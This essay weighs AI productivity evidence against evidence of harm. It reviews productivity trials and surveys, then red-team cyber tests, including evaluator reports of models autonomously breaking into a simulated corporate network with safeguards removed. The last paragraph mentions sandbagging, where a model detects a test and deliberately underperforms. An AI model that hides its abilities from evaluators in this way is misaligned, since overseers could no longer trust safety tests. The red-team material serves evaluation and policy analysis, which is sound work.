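# Weighing the Benefits of AI Against Its Harms When the Evidence Differs in Kind

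## The decision and the two bodies of evidence

When a company finishes training an AI model, a program that turns requests into text, code or actions on a computer, it has to decide who may use the model. A government may then have to decide whether to let that choice stand. Both decisions require weighing the model's benefits against its harms, which is routine in medicine and road building but harder with AI because the evidence for each comes from different kinds of study. The benefits are usually measured in productivity trials, which track time saved or output gained, while evidence of harm usually comes from staged attacks, laboratory demonstrations and databases of single incidents. In a staged attack, testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model.

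The decision usually has to be made before better studies are available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to those risks.

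### What a developer or a government can choose

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access through the developer's own application, access through a cloud service or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Four options cover most of what matters for weighing benefits against harms.

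| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The developer's own staff | Release it later |
| Limited access | Invited or vetted users | Watch how they use it, then widen or end access |
| General access | Anyone, through an application or API | Monitor use, block accounts, change safeguards, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Publish updates, which users may ignore |

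Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware. That lets a hospital keep its data in-house and lets poorer researchers study a system they could never afford to train. It also lets an attacker remove the safeguards without being observed. A developer who withholds the weights and regrets it has lost time but can still publish them, whereas nobody can recall the copies after publication.

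A laboratory can limit access for strategic reasons as well as out of caution. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare two release options for a laboratory. A public release equips attackers and defenders at the same time, while an early release to defenders alone leaves attackers one generation behind.

Governments have a similar range of options, from leaving the developer's choice alone, to requiring tests or disclosures, to forbidding a form of release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, advises targeted interventions that balance the technology's benefits against its material risks. That advice is sensible, but it leaves open how to balance them.

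### Why the break-in cannot be subtracted from the hours

In a hypothetical case, a trial finds that Model X saves office workers two hours a week, and 100,000 workers would use it. In a test before release, the model also breaks into a simulated company network.

The hours saved come to 200,000 a week, or 10 million over a working year of 50 weeks. At $40 an hour, the gain is worth about $400 million a year. The break-in test doesn't give an annual loss to subtract from that gain, because it shows only that one model succeeded in one set-up. The annual loss depends on how many people would use Model X to attack real networks, how often they would get past real defences, how much damage each success would do, and how many of those break-ins would have happened anyway.

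Suppose release leads to 10 extra break-ins a year, each causing $1 million in losses. The total loss is $10 million, a fortieth of the gain. With 1,000 extra break-ins, it is $1 billion, two and a half times the gain. The test result is equally consistent with both numbers of break-ins, and repeating the test would not help to choose between them because it would only confirm that the model can do what was tested.

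Better testing of the same kind will not close this gap, because the two bodies of evidence differ in what unit they measure, whether they have a comparison group, whose behaviour they observe, how often the effect occurs, how large it is, and who funds and publishes the work.

### The unit and the comparison group

A productivity trial measures people's work in hours or output per person. A staged attack, or red-team test, measures what someone can get a model to do, and the result is a success or a failure. An incident database counts events. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that red-teaming looks for worst cases and does not estimate the average effect on a population. The shared term "uplift" is also misleading because some organisations use it for any improvement in human performance from AI, and others only for the help AI gives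 to people attempting harm. Here it means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use, whether the task is beneficial or harmful.

Measuring uplift requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system. If a worker finishes a report in three hours with Model X and would otherwise have needed five, the counterfactual is five hours and the saving is two. The same worker can't write a report for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers compare groups of workers. They use randomisation to decide who gets the model. If workers chose for themselves, faster and more curious workers might be more likely to pick Model X, and researchers could mistake their existing speed for an effect of the model.

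A red-team test usually has no control group, which would be a second, equally skilled team attacking the same network with ordinary hacking tools. A successful break-in therefore shows that the attack is possible with Model X, but not whether it would have been possible without the model. The test doesn't need a control group to show that an attack is possible, but readers go wrong when they treat the result as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

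A comparison group also lets researchers measure uncertainty. Because they observe only a sample, they report a confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the sample's results. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions. If the interval for Model X runs from half an hour to three and a half hours, the weekly gain could be as low as 50,000 hours or as high as 350,000. There is no such interval for the single break-in's effect on the world.

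Researchers can add a comparison group to the harm side, as uplift trials do for dangerous tasks, but a small trial gives only weak evidence. Suppose 30 novices attack the practice network with Model X and 30 without it. If Model X truly doubles the success rate, from 10 to 20 per cent, the trial has only about a one in five chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold. This chance is called statistical power, and raising it to the customary 80 per cent would take about 200 people in each group.

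Now suppose that three of the 30 succeed without the model and six of the 30 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the researchers report a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. The confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points fewer successes to about 28 points more, so the data fit both a slight hindrance and an almost fourfold increase. A hurried reader may still take the null result to mean that the model is harmless. Low power also distorts the evidence of benefits, but in the other direction, because a small trial that finds a significant gain tends to overstate its size.

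According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a well-founded claim should name the population, the task, the estimated change with its interval, the counterfactual and the period of the study. These details can be given for the two hours a week, but most of them can't be given for the break-in.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm-side counterpart of the counterfactual. It is the risk a release adds to the risk already posed by other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it: describe the threat and the attacker, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives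 accurate information about dangerous pathogens, which adds little risk if the same information is easy to find through a web search.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against the steps. Most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools people already have, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) refines this comparison by including how long withholding a model would delay each kind of actor. Keeping Model X private does little good if criminals have a close substitute and network defenders do not.

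Judging releases by marginal risk can mislead because small increases accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten successive releases adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, every step looks tolerable, but the total rises by 63 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues say that the marginal risk framework also has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk, and that it ignores what is lost by not releasing. To be consistent, we should count only the benefits that a release adds to those already available. If the 100,000 workers already have a rival model that saves them each an hour and a half a week, Model X saves them only another half an hour, and its total benefit falls from 200,000 hours a week to 50,000.

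### Typical users, rare attackers and exposure

A productivity trial is designed to study typical users, though its participants often resemble them only loosely, since volunteers from online platforms tend to be more comfortable with technology than the average office worker. In a red-team test, the testers imitate a rare and determined attacker, who may not exist among the 100,000 workers at all. The result depends on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many attempts they get and which tools the model can access. It also depends on which attacker they imitate, because a lone hacker and a state intelligence service differ in skill, money and patience. A red-team test can help show what such attackers could do, which an average over ordinary users cannot, but it doesn't measure how many of them there are.

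The benefit and the harm also differ in how often they occur. The two hours recur every week for nearly everyone, so a few hundred workers over a month generate thousands of observations. A disastrous break-in might happen once in many millions of uses, too rarely for any affordable trial to detect. A count of rare harms means little without the exposure, which is the number of uses, people or miles in which the harm could have occurred. Five break-ins in a thousand uses would be far too many, but five in a billion might be fewer than the tools Model X replaced would have caused. Incident databases generally record the number of incidents but not the exposure.

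A clean record can mislead in the same way. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew, and that the successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed almost two times in five.

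Some AI harms have already occurred. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery as well documented, but note that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, one participant says that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

### Who pays and who publishes

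Developers hold much of the evidence on both benefits and harms. They know how their models behaved in internal tests, and they choose what to disclose. As in other industries, a company can run three trials and publish only the most favorable one, leaving readers with an inflated average of the benefits. Developers also have an incentive to keep quiet about harms. Casper and colleagues cite Microsoft, which never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in early 2023. They also quote legal advice warning companies that internal notes about dangers can surface in court.

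Selection probably also works in the opposite direction. A successful attack makes a more striking publication than twenty failed ones, so the public record of staged attacks may overstate how often they work. Outside testers cannot easily correct either bias, because they often lack the access to models that company staff have.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that outsiders must be able to verify AI companies' safety claims, and they draw on the histories of tobacco and energy to explain why. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies' internal documents described climate risks that were missing from the public debate. The group expressly declines to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Calls for more evidence deserve the same scrutiny as safety claims. Casper and colleagues note that a 2024 article urging evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five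 of whom had commercial ties that the article did not disclose.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat a demonstrated possibility as a measured harm. For example, someone might hear that Model X broke into a network and conclude that its release will cost companies a billion dollars. They haven't considered how many attackers there are, how strong real defences are, or what tools attackers already have, any of which could reduce the figure to almost nothing.

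The opposite mistake is to treat an unmeasured harm as zero. This often takes the form of a rule about timing. For example, the investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. That rule gives a harm no weight until someone measures it. Casper and colleagues object that it systematically neglects whatever is hard to study or has never happened before. Failing to find a flaw is also only weak evidence that none exists, because red teams miss flaws, especially when they have little time or access.

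Bommasani and colleagues add that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They are right that predictions count as evidence, but predictions about AI are weaker evidence than predictions about bombs. Physics reliably explains what a bomb will do, while researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output.

Findings of low risk also go out of date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used one for this. They expected this to change as models improved. Two years later Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations.

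One mistake would be to withhold Model X because of the break-in alone. Its would-be users could then lose 10 million hours a year, and no incident database would record the loss. The other would be to publish its weights because nobody has measured the harm, which could put a working attack tool into permanent circulation.

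## What productivity studies show about benefits

Researchers have four main ways of estimating the counterfactual, which for Model X's users is how the same week would have gone without the model. In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI. When a firm introduces a tool gradually, researchers can compare workers who have it with colleagues who are still waiting. They can use national employment records to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. Or they can survey users, who estimate the difference themselves. These methods are listed from strongest to weakest as evidence of cause, but a stronger method can cover far fewer people. The best-known trial followed 16 people, while the study based on employment records drew on 25,000.

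### A randomised trial with 16 programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested the AI coding tools available between February and June 2025. They worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their 16 participants were experienced contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help write. The participants had worked on their project for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

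Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task, so the same person did some with AI and some without. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked, but they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The measured effect was the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, so a negative result would mean that AI saved time.

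The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip. This matters because some earlier studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done. It may write wordier code, and people may split one job into several. Other trials set artificial exercises. In one that Becker and colleagues criticise, programmers finished 56 per cent faster with AI, but the exercise was to build a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the code in models' training data.

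The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38 per cent.

The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the slowdown could have been trivial or severe. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, including the projects' size, their strict standards and the programmers' limited practice with the tools. They found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to the setting. They also warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail in the same setting.

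The 19 per cent figure is out of date because it describes tools that developers have since replaced. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what the researchers measured is still relevant, because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on users' beliefs.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In the raw estimates, published in February (METR 2026), tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Tasks took the new developers 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

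METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. Those developers tend to expect the most from AI, so losing them biases the estimated speedup downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse and added to the bias.

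Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. This also biases the estimate downwards. Some developers abandoned tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that group. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, working without AI looks faster than it was.

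AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, also made it hard for developers to say how long each task had taken. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several at once. A developer who logged the whole wait would make AI look slower than it is, and one who left out the time spent supervising the agent would make it look faster.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) pooled the two groups and found a speedup of 6 per cent. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that the missing half resembled the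 observed cases where AI had helped most. That raised the estimate to about 20 per cent. TFD chose assumptions that lean high, but the true figure could still be above 20 per cent, because no one knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks, and cutting a job from 20 hours to two, for example, saves 90 per cent.

This result is a problem for using trials to settle how much AI helps, because trials need people who will work without AI, and fewer will as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the jobs that suit AI best, but would bring back some of the artificiality that the 2025 trial avoided.

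### A customer-support rollout

When a firm introduces a tool in stages, the workers still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group without anyone having to volunteer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. An AI assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to suggest replies that the workers could send, edit or ignore. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. The firm had a limited budget and only two people to train the staff, so members of the same team got the tool at different times.

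Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the assistant helped workers resolve 0.30 more chats an hour, a gain of 15 per cent. The raw difference was larger. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47 per cent more than the 1.7 resolved by those who never got it. But the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, and even their rise to 2.5 could partly reflect growing experience or an easier time of year. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among workers who got the tool with the change over the same months among workers who had not. They also allowed for each person's usual speed and time in the job.

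The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That could be wrong here, because managers chose who was trained first and may have favoured their stronger staff. When the researchers instead used the date the tool first reached each worker's team, the estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 chats an hour. A pilot with about 50 workers, half chosen at random to get the tool, pointed to similar gains, but the researchers couldn't identify its control group and had to use all the other workers without the tool as the comparison.

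The gains also varied widely between workers. Less skilled workers resolved 30 per cent more issues an hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and their conversations got slightly worse. A company with a veteran support team therefore shouldn't expect the average gain of 15 per cent.

By the time the study appeared in a journal, the rollout was about four years old. A newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), complicates the finding about quality. It reports that AI made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again, which was the objective measure of quality. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated the benefit.

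### Danish employment records

If AI makes workers much more productive, their pay or hours might eventually change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such changes in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared AI users with non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

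Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT and did not widen afterwards. The estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent, and the result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

This null result has a narrow confidence interval that excludes large effects, whereas the result of the small hacking trial imagined earlier was consistent with almost any effect. But the study measured pay and hours, not output. A worker who finishes a report in three hours instead of five and then starts another produces more, even though their recorded pay and hours stay the same. The records also end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. Comparing users with non-users can miss effects on both groups,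 though the paper's checks suggest these were small.

An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at only 3 per cent and found that little of it translated into higher wages. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was wide but that businesses had so far perceived little effect on employment or productivity.

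In the Danish records, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people moved to raise average earnings. AI may have helped them make the move, or people new to a job may find chatbots especially useful.

### What users say they save

Surveys produce the largest estimates. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and reported an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average covers only scientists who reported a net saving. If 80 per cent of the sample saved seven hours and the rest saved nothing,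 the average for everyone would be 5.6 hours. The journalist Peter Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users.

The seven hours are self-reported, with no control group and no measurement of time spent. The programmers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they had done themselves, and scientists have an even harder judgment to make because they have to imagine a week without AI. That doesn't mean the true figure is zero, because the programmers worked in an unusual setting and nobody knows how far their error applies to other people.

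"Time saved" is ambiguous when people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She may report nine hours saved, but if she would never have built the chart without AI, she has spent an hour and gained whatever the chart is worth to her. METR (2026) therefore asked about value as well as speed in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said that AI made the work three times as fast, but the median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

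Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two measures of value. It could see the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Records of AI use can replace some guesswork in estimating productivity gains. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken an experienced engineer. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures cover only the tasks people chose to give the agent, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

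### From a faster task to a better-off society

How much time AI saves across a whole job depends on how much of the job is spent on the tasks it speeds up. Suppose AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 30 per cent, and these tasks fill a fifth of a 40-hour week. Eight hours of work then takes 5.6, which saves 2.4 hours, or 6 per cent of the week. Even if AI did the tasks instantly, the saving would be only 20 per cent. This is one reason why an effect can be large in a trial but small across a workforce. For example, a 56 per cent saving on a twentieth of someone's job is a saving of about 3 per cent overall.

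Even the 6 per cent gain does not account for time spent checking the output or waiting for the next stage of the work. The table continues the example with invented deductions, each representing something that researchers have observed.

| Step | Assumption | Minutes gained per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster tasks | 30 per cent less time on a fifth of the job | 144 | 6% |
| Quality | Checking takes a quarter of the saving | 108 | 4.5% |
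| Bottlenecks | Half of the remaining time adds nothing to finished work | 54 | 2.25% |
| Existing tools | A rival tool would have provided three-quarters of the gain | 13.5 | 0.56% |

Deducting a quarter of the time saved to allow for checking is not excessive. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A reported saving that already excludes checking time needs no such deduction. Mistakes that checking misses take up more time later, often other people's.

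Bottlenecks matter because most work passes through several stages. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month, coming up with hypotheses faster won't increase that number, although better hypotheses might make the experiments more valuable. About 44 per cent of the scientists in the survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

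Evidence from other workers also suggests that saving time does not necessarily increase output. A separate survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), found a correlation of 0.008 between the time people said they saved and the change in their output, which is practically no relationship. Of the users surveyed, 36 per cent reported lower output than before they had AI. These figures are also self-reported, and the paper predicts that output will improve as people get used to the tools. In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took extra breaks or leisure. The benefit of moving that time depends on the value of the other tasks.

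The last row accounts for what people would have used instead, again assuming that a rival already saves users an hour and a half of the two hours Model X saves them. The same deductions would reduce Model X's $400 million annual benefit to about $37.5 million. At $1 million per break-in, about 38 extra break-ins a year would then cancel the benefit, rather than 400. Release decisions can therefore depend on assumptions that the productivity trial didn't test.

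Danish users' pay did not rise, so any benefit went to their employers or customers, or to the workers themselves through easier or more pleasant work. A simple sum of benefits would count all of these equally. It should leave out gains that only move money around, as when an advertising agency uses AI to win a client from a competitor. It should also subtract the burden on people who never chose to use AI. Among Danish teachers who had not used chatbots, 10 per cent reported new work because of them, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A trial that measured how much faster students write essays would not count this extra work.

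Forecasts of AI's effect on whole economies differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They contrast this with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei's figure measures lost jobs rather than benefits, but it implies that AI will take over far more work than Acemoglu's forecast does. The Danish results seem closer to Acemoglu's forecast, though they come from chatbots in 2024 and provide little evidence about agents.

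Productivity statistics also leave out most of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A free chatbot might be worth $20 a month to someone and add nothing to recorded spending. Researchers can estimate this value by asking people what they would give up to keep the product. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had to use an AI model to estimate the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and nobody actually had to give anything up. The respondents were also technical workers thinking about their jobs, so the figure is a poor guide to what a household gains from a chatbot.

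### Reasons to expect error in both directions

Critics have good reason to suspect that published estimates of AI's benefits are too high, because companies that sell AI produce some of the most prominent studies. The Google survey is one example. Another is *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), whose authors all have ties to OpenAI. *Science at the Frontier* analysed the messages of 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in one of the company's plans, and reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. This figure measures expectations, not results, and people who sign up for a product are not a neutral group to ask. Company authorship doesn't make a result false, though, and Google's team did report the growing backlogs and the burden of checking.

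Many trials are also too short to show whether people learn from AI or come to depend on it. Some researchers have begun running longer ones. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field experiment in patent drafting. Three of the seven researchers also belonged to the Google team behind the scientists' survey, so longer trials do not necessarily solve the problem of company involvement.

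Volunteers can bias a study's estimate of AI's benefits in either direction, depending on what they volunteer for. People who answer a survey about AI may be unusually keen on it, which would inflate the estimate. METR got replies to its survey from only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed. In a trial, those who agree to work without AI may be unusually indifferent to it, which would lower the estimate.

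Studies of older models usually understate the benefits of current ones. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the main productivity studies and states that all of them tested "a first-generation tool", meaning one that completes text or answers questions rather than acting as an agent. Newer tools can do more of a job, though they may also produce more output that someone has to check.

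Supporters of AI reply that the studies miss some categories of benefit. A trial that fixes its tasks in advance cannot measure work that nobody would have attempted without AI. The customer-support workers remained faster than before the rollout even when the assistant was down, so they had apparently learned something lasting. Measures of office productivity also leave out the cancers that AI helps radiologists catch and the security flaws it helps defenders find before attackers do.

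This reply is correct but incomplete. An unmeasured benefit should no more count as zero than an unmeasured harm should. But anyone who wants to count lives saved as a benefit still has to estimate how many patients the AI reached and how many of them would have been saved by doctors without it.

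## What red-team tests show about harms

Red teams pick the conditions most likely to bring out a dangerous ability, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing those conditions.

### How testers build a red-team test

Testers start with a goal whose completion they can check, such as copying a protected file or taking control of a particular computer. In the simplest version, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

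Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these challenges lack the realism and complexity of a real attack and rarely represent the monitoring that defenders use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry out many steps in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

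The testers also decide whether to leave safeguards in place, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that block those requests. A test with safeguards measures how well the finished product resists misuse, and removing them shows what the underlying model can do. A developer that offers the model only through an API needs both results. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards matters more, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

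A model's score on a hacking test depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reviews about fifteen sets of hacking tests and shows that their scoring rules vary. Some tests require the model to succeed on a single attempt, while OpenAI's own cyber ranges require only one success in 16 attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance on each independent attempt would score 10 per cent under the first rule and 81 per cent under the second. The single-attempt rule suits cases where a failed first attempt would alert the defenders, and the 16-attempt rule suits cases where the attacker can retry easily without being noticed.

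### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the most striking recent result. Zero Energy is a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier simulated networks, AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find an unintended way in.

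AISI tested three OpenAI models, which worked without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on every run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

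The test differs from a real attack in several ways, and these differences do not all bias the result in the same direction. The table is based on the conditions described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition or result | Makes a real attack look easier or harder than it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Easier, for someone using the public version | The public version refuses or limits help with hacking |
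| No security team responding | Easier | Real defenders might notice the intruder and shut it out |
| Extra starting access, caused by a set-up error | Easier, for an attack from outside | The models could reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials |
| Success in every completed run | Easier, as a guide to other companies | Every run attacked the same network |
| Median cost of $168 | Easier | The figure covers use of the model, but not choosing a victim or profiting from the break-in |
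| No internet access and no human help | Harder | A real attacker could download tools and steer the model |
| Small network without cloud systems or real users | Could be either | There are fewer ways in, but also less to search |

The lack of a security team is probably the most important condition. Nobody was watching for an intruder during those 15 hours, so the test does not show whether the models could have stayed hidden or done lasting damage. The extra access also matters because it let the models skip some of the work of gaining a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

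AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, since more time or better instructions could only reveal more of it. But the danger to a particular company could be lower than the test suggests if the company has alert defenders and the attacker has only the public version of the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 per cent for its success rate there. The runs don't show how often it would succeed against other networks.

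Results from another evaluator, Irregular, show how much the choice of target matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the older Astra model that Irregular ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets, which have the strongest defences. Yet it beat AISI's hardened network every time it finished a run, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty.

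That ambiguity affects how companies classify their models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. The rating describes what a model can do, so a model could deserve it even if no one has used it in a crime.

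### What a success or a failure proves

The Zero Energy result, like Model X's break-in, shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would happen or how much the model adds to existing tools.

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same network in AISI's test and failed, which suggests that OpenAI's models improved quickly within a few months. But the test does not show how the Astra models compare with skilled people using ordinary hacking software, since AISI reported no human attempts. Some news coverage contrasted the five hours the model needed to complete the range with the five months AISI spent building it, but Thesis9 points out that these are different tasks.

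A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that scores were still rising as the models received more computing power. A failed run also doesn't show which ability was missing. According to The Decoder, AISI's ranges cannot show whether a model lacks hacking skills or loses track of its plan during a long attack.

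Small numbers of attempts add to the problem. Before Zero Energy, Epoch AI noted that Mythos Preview had completed another AISI range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would break in after three or four attempts on average.

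The model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts wouldn't solve this, because the model could hold back every time.

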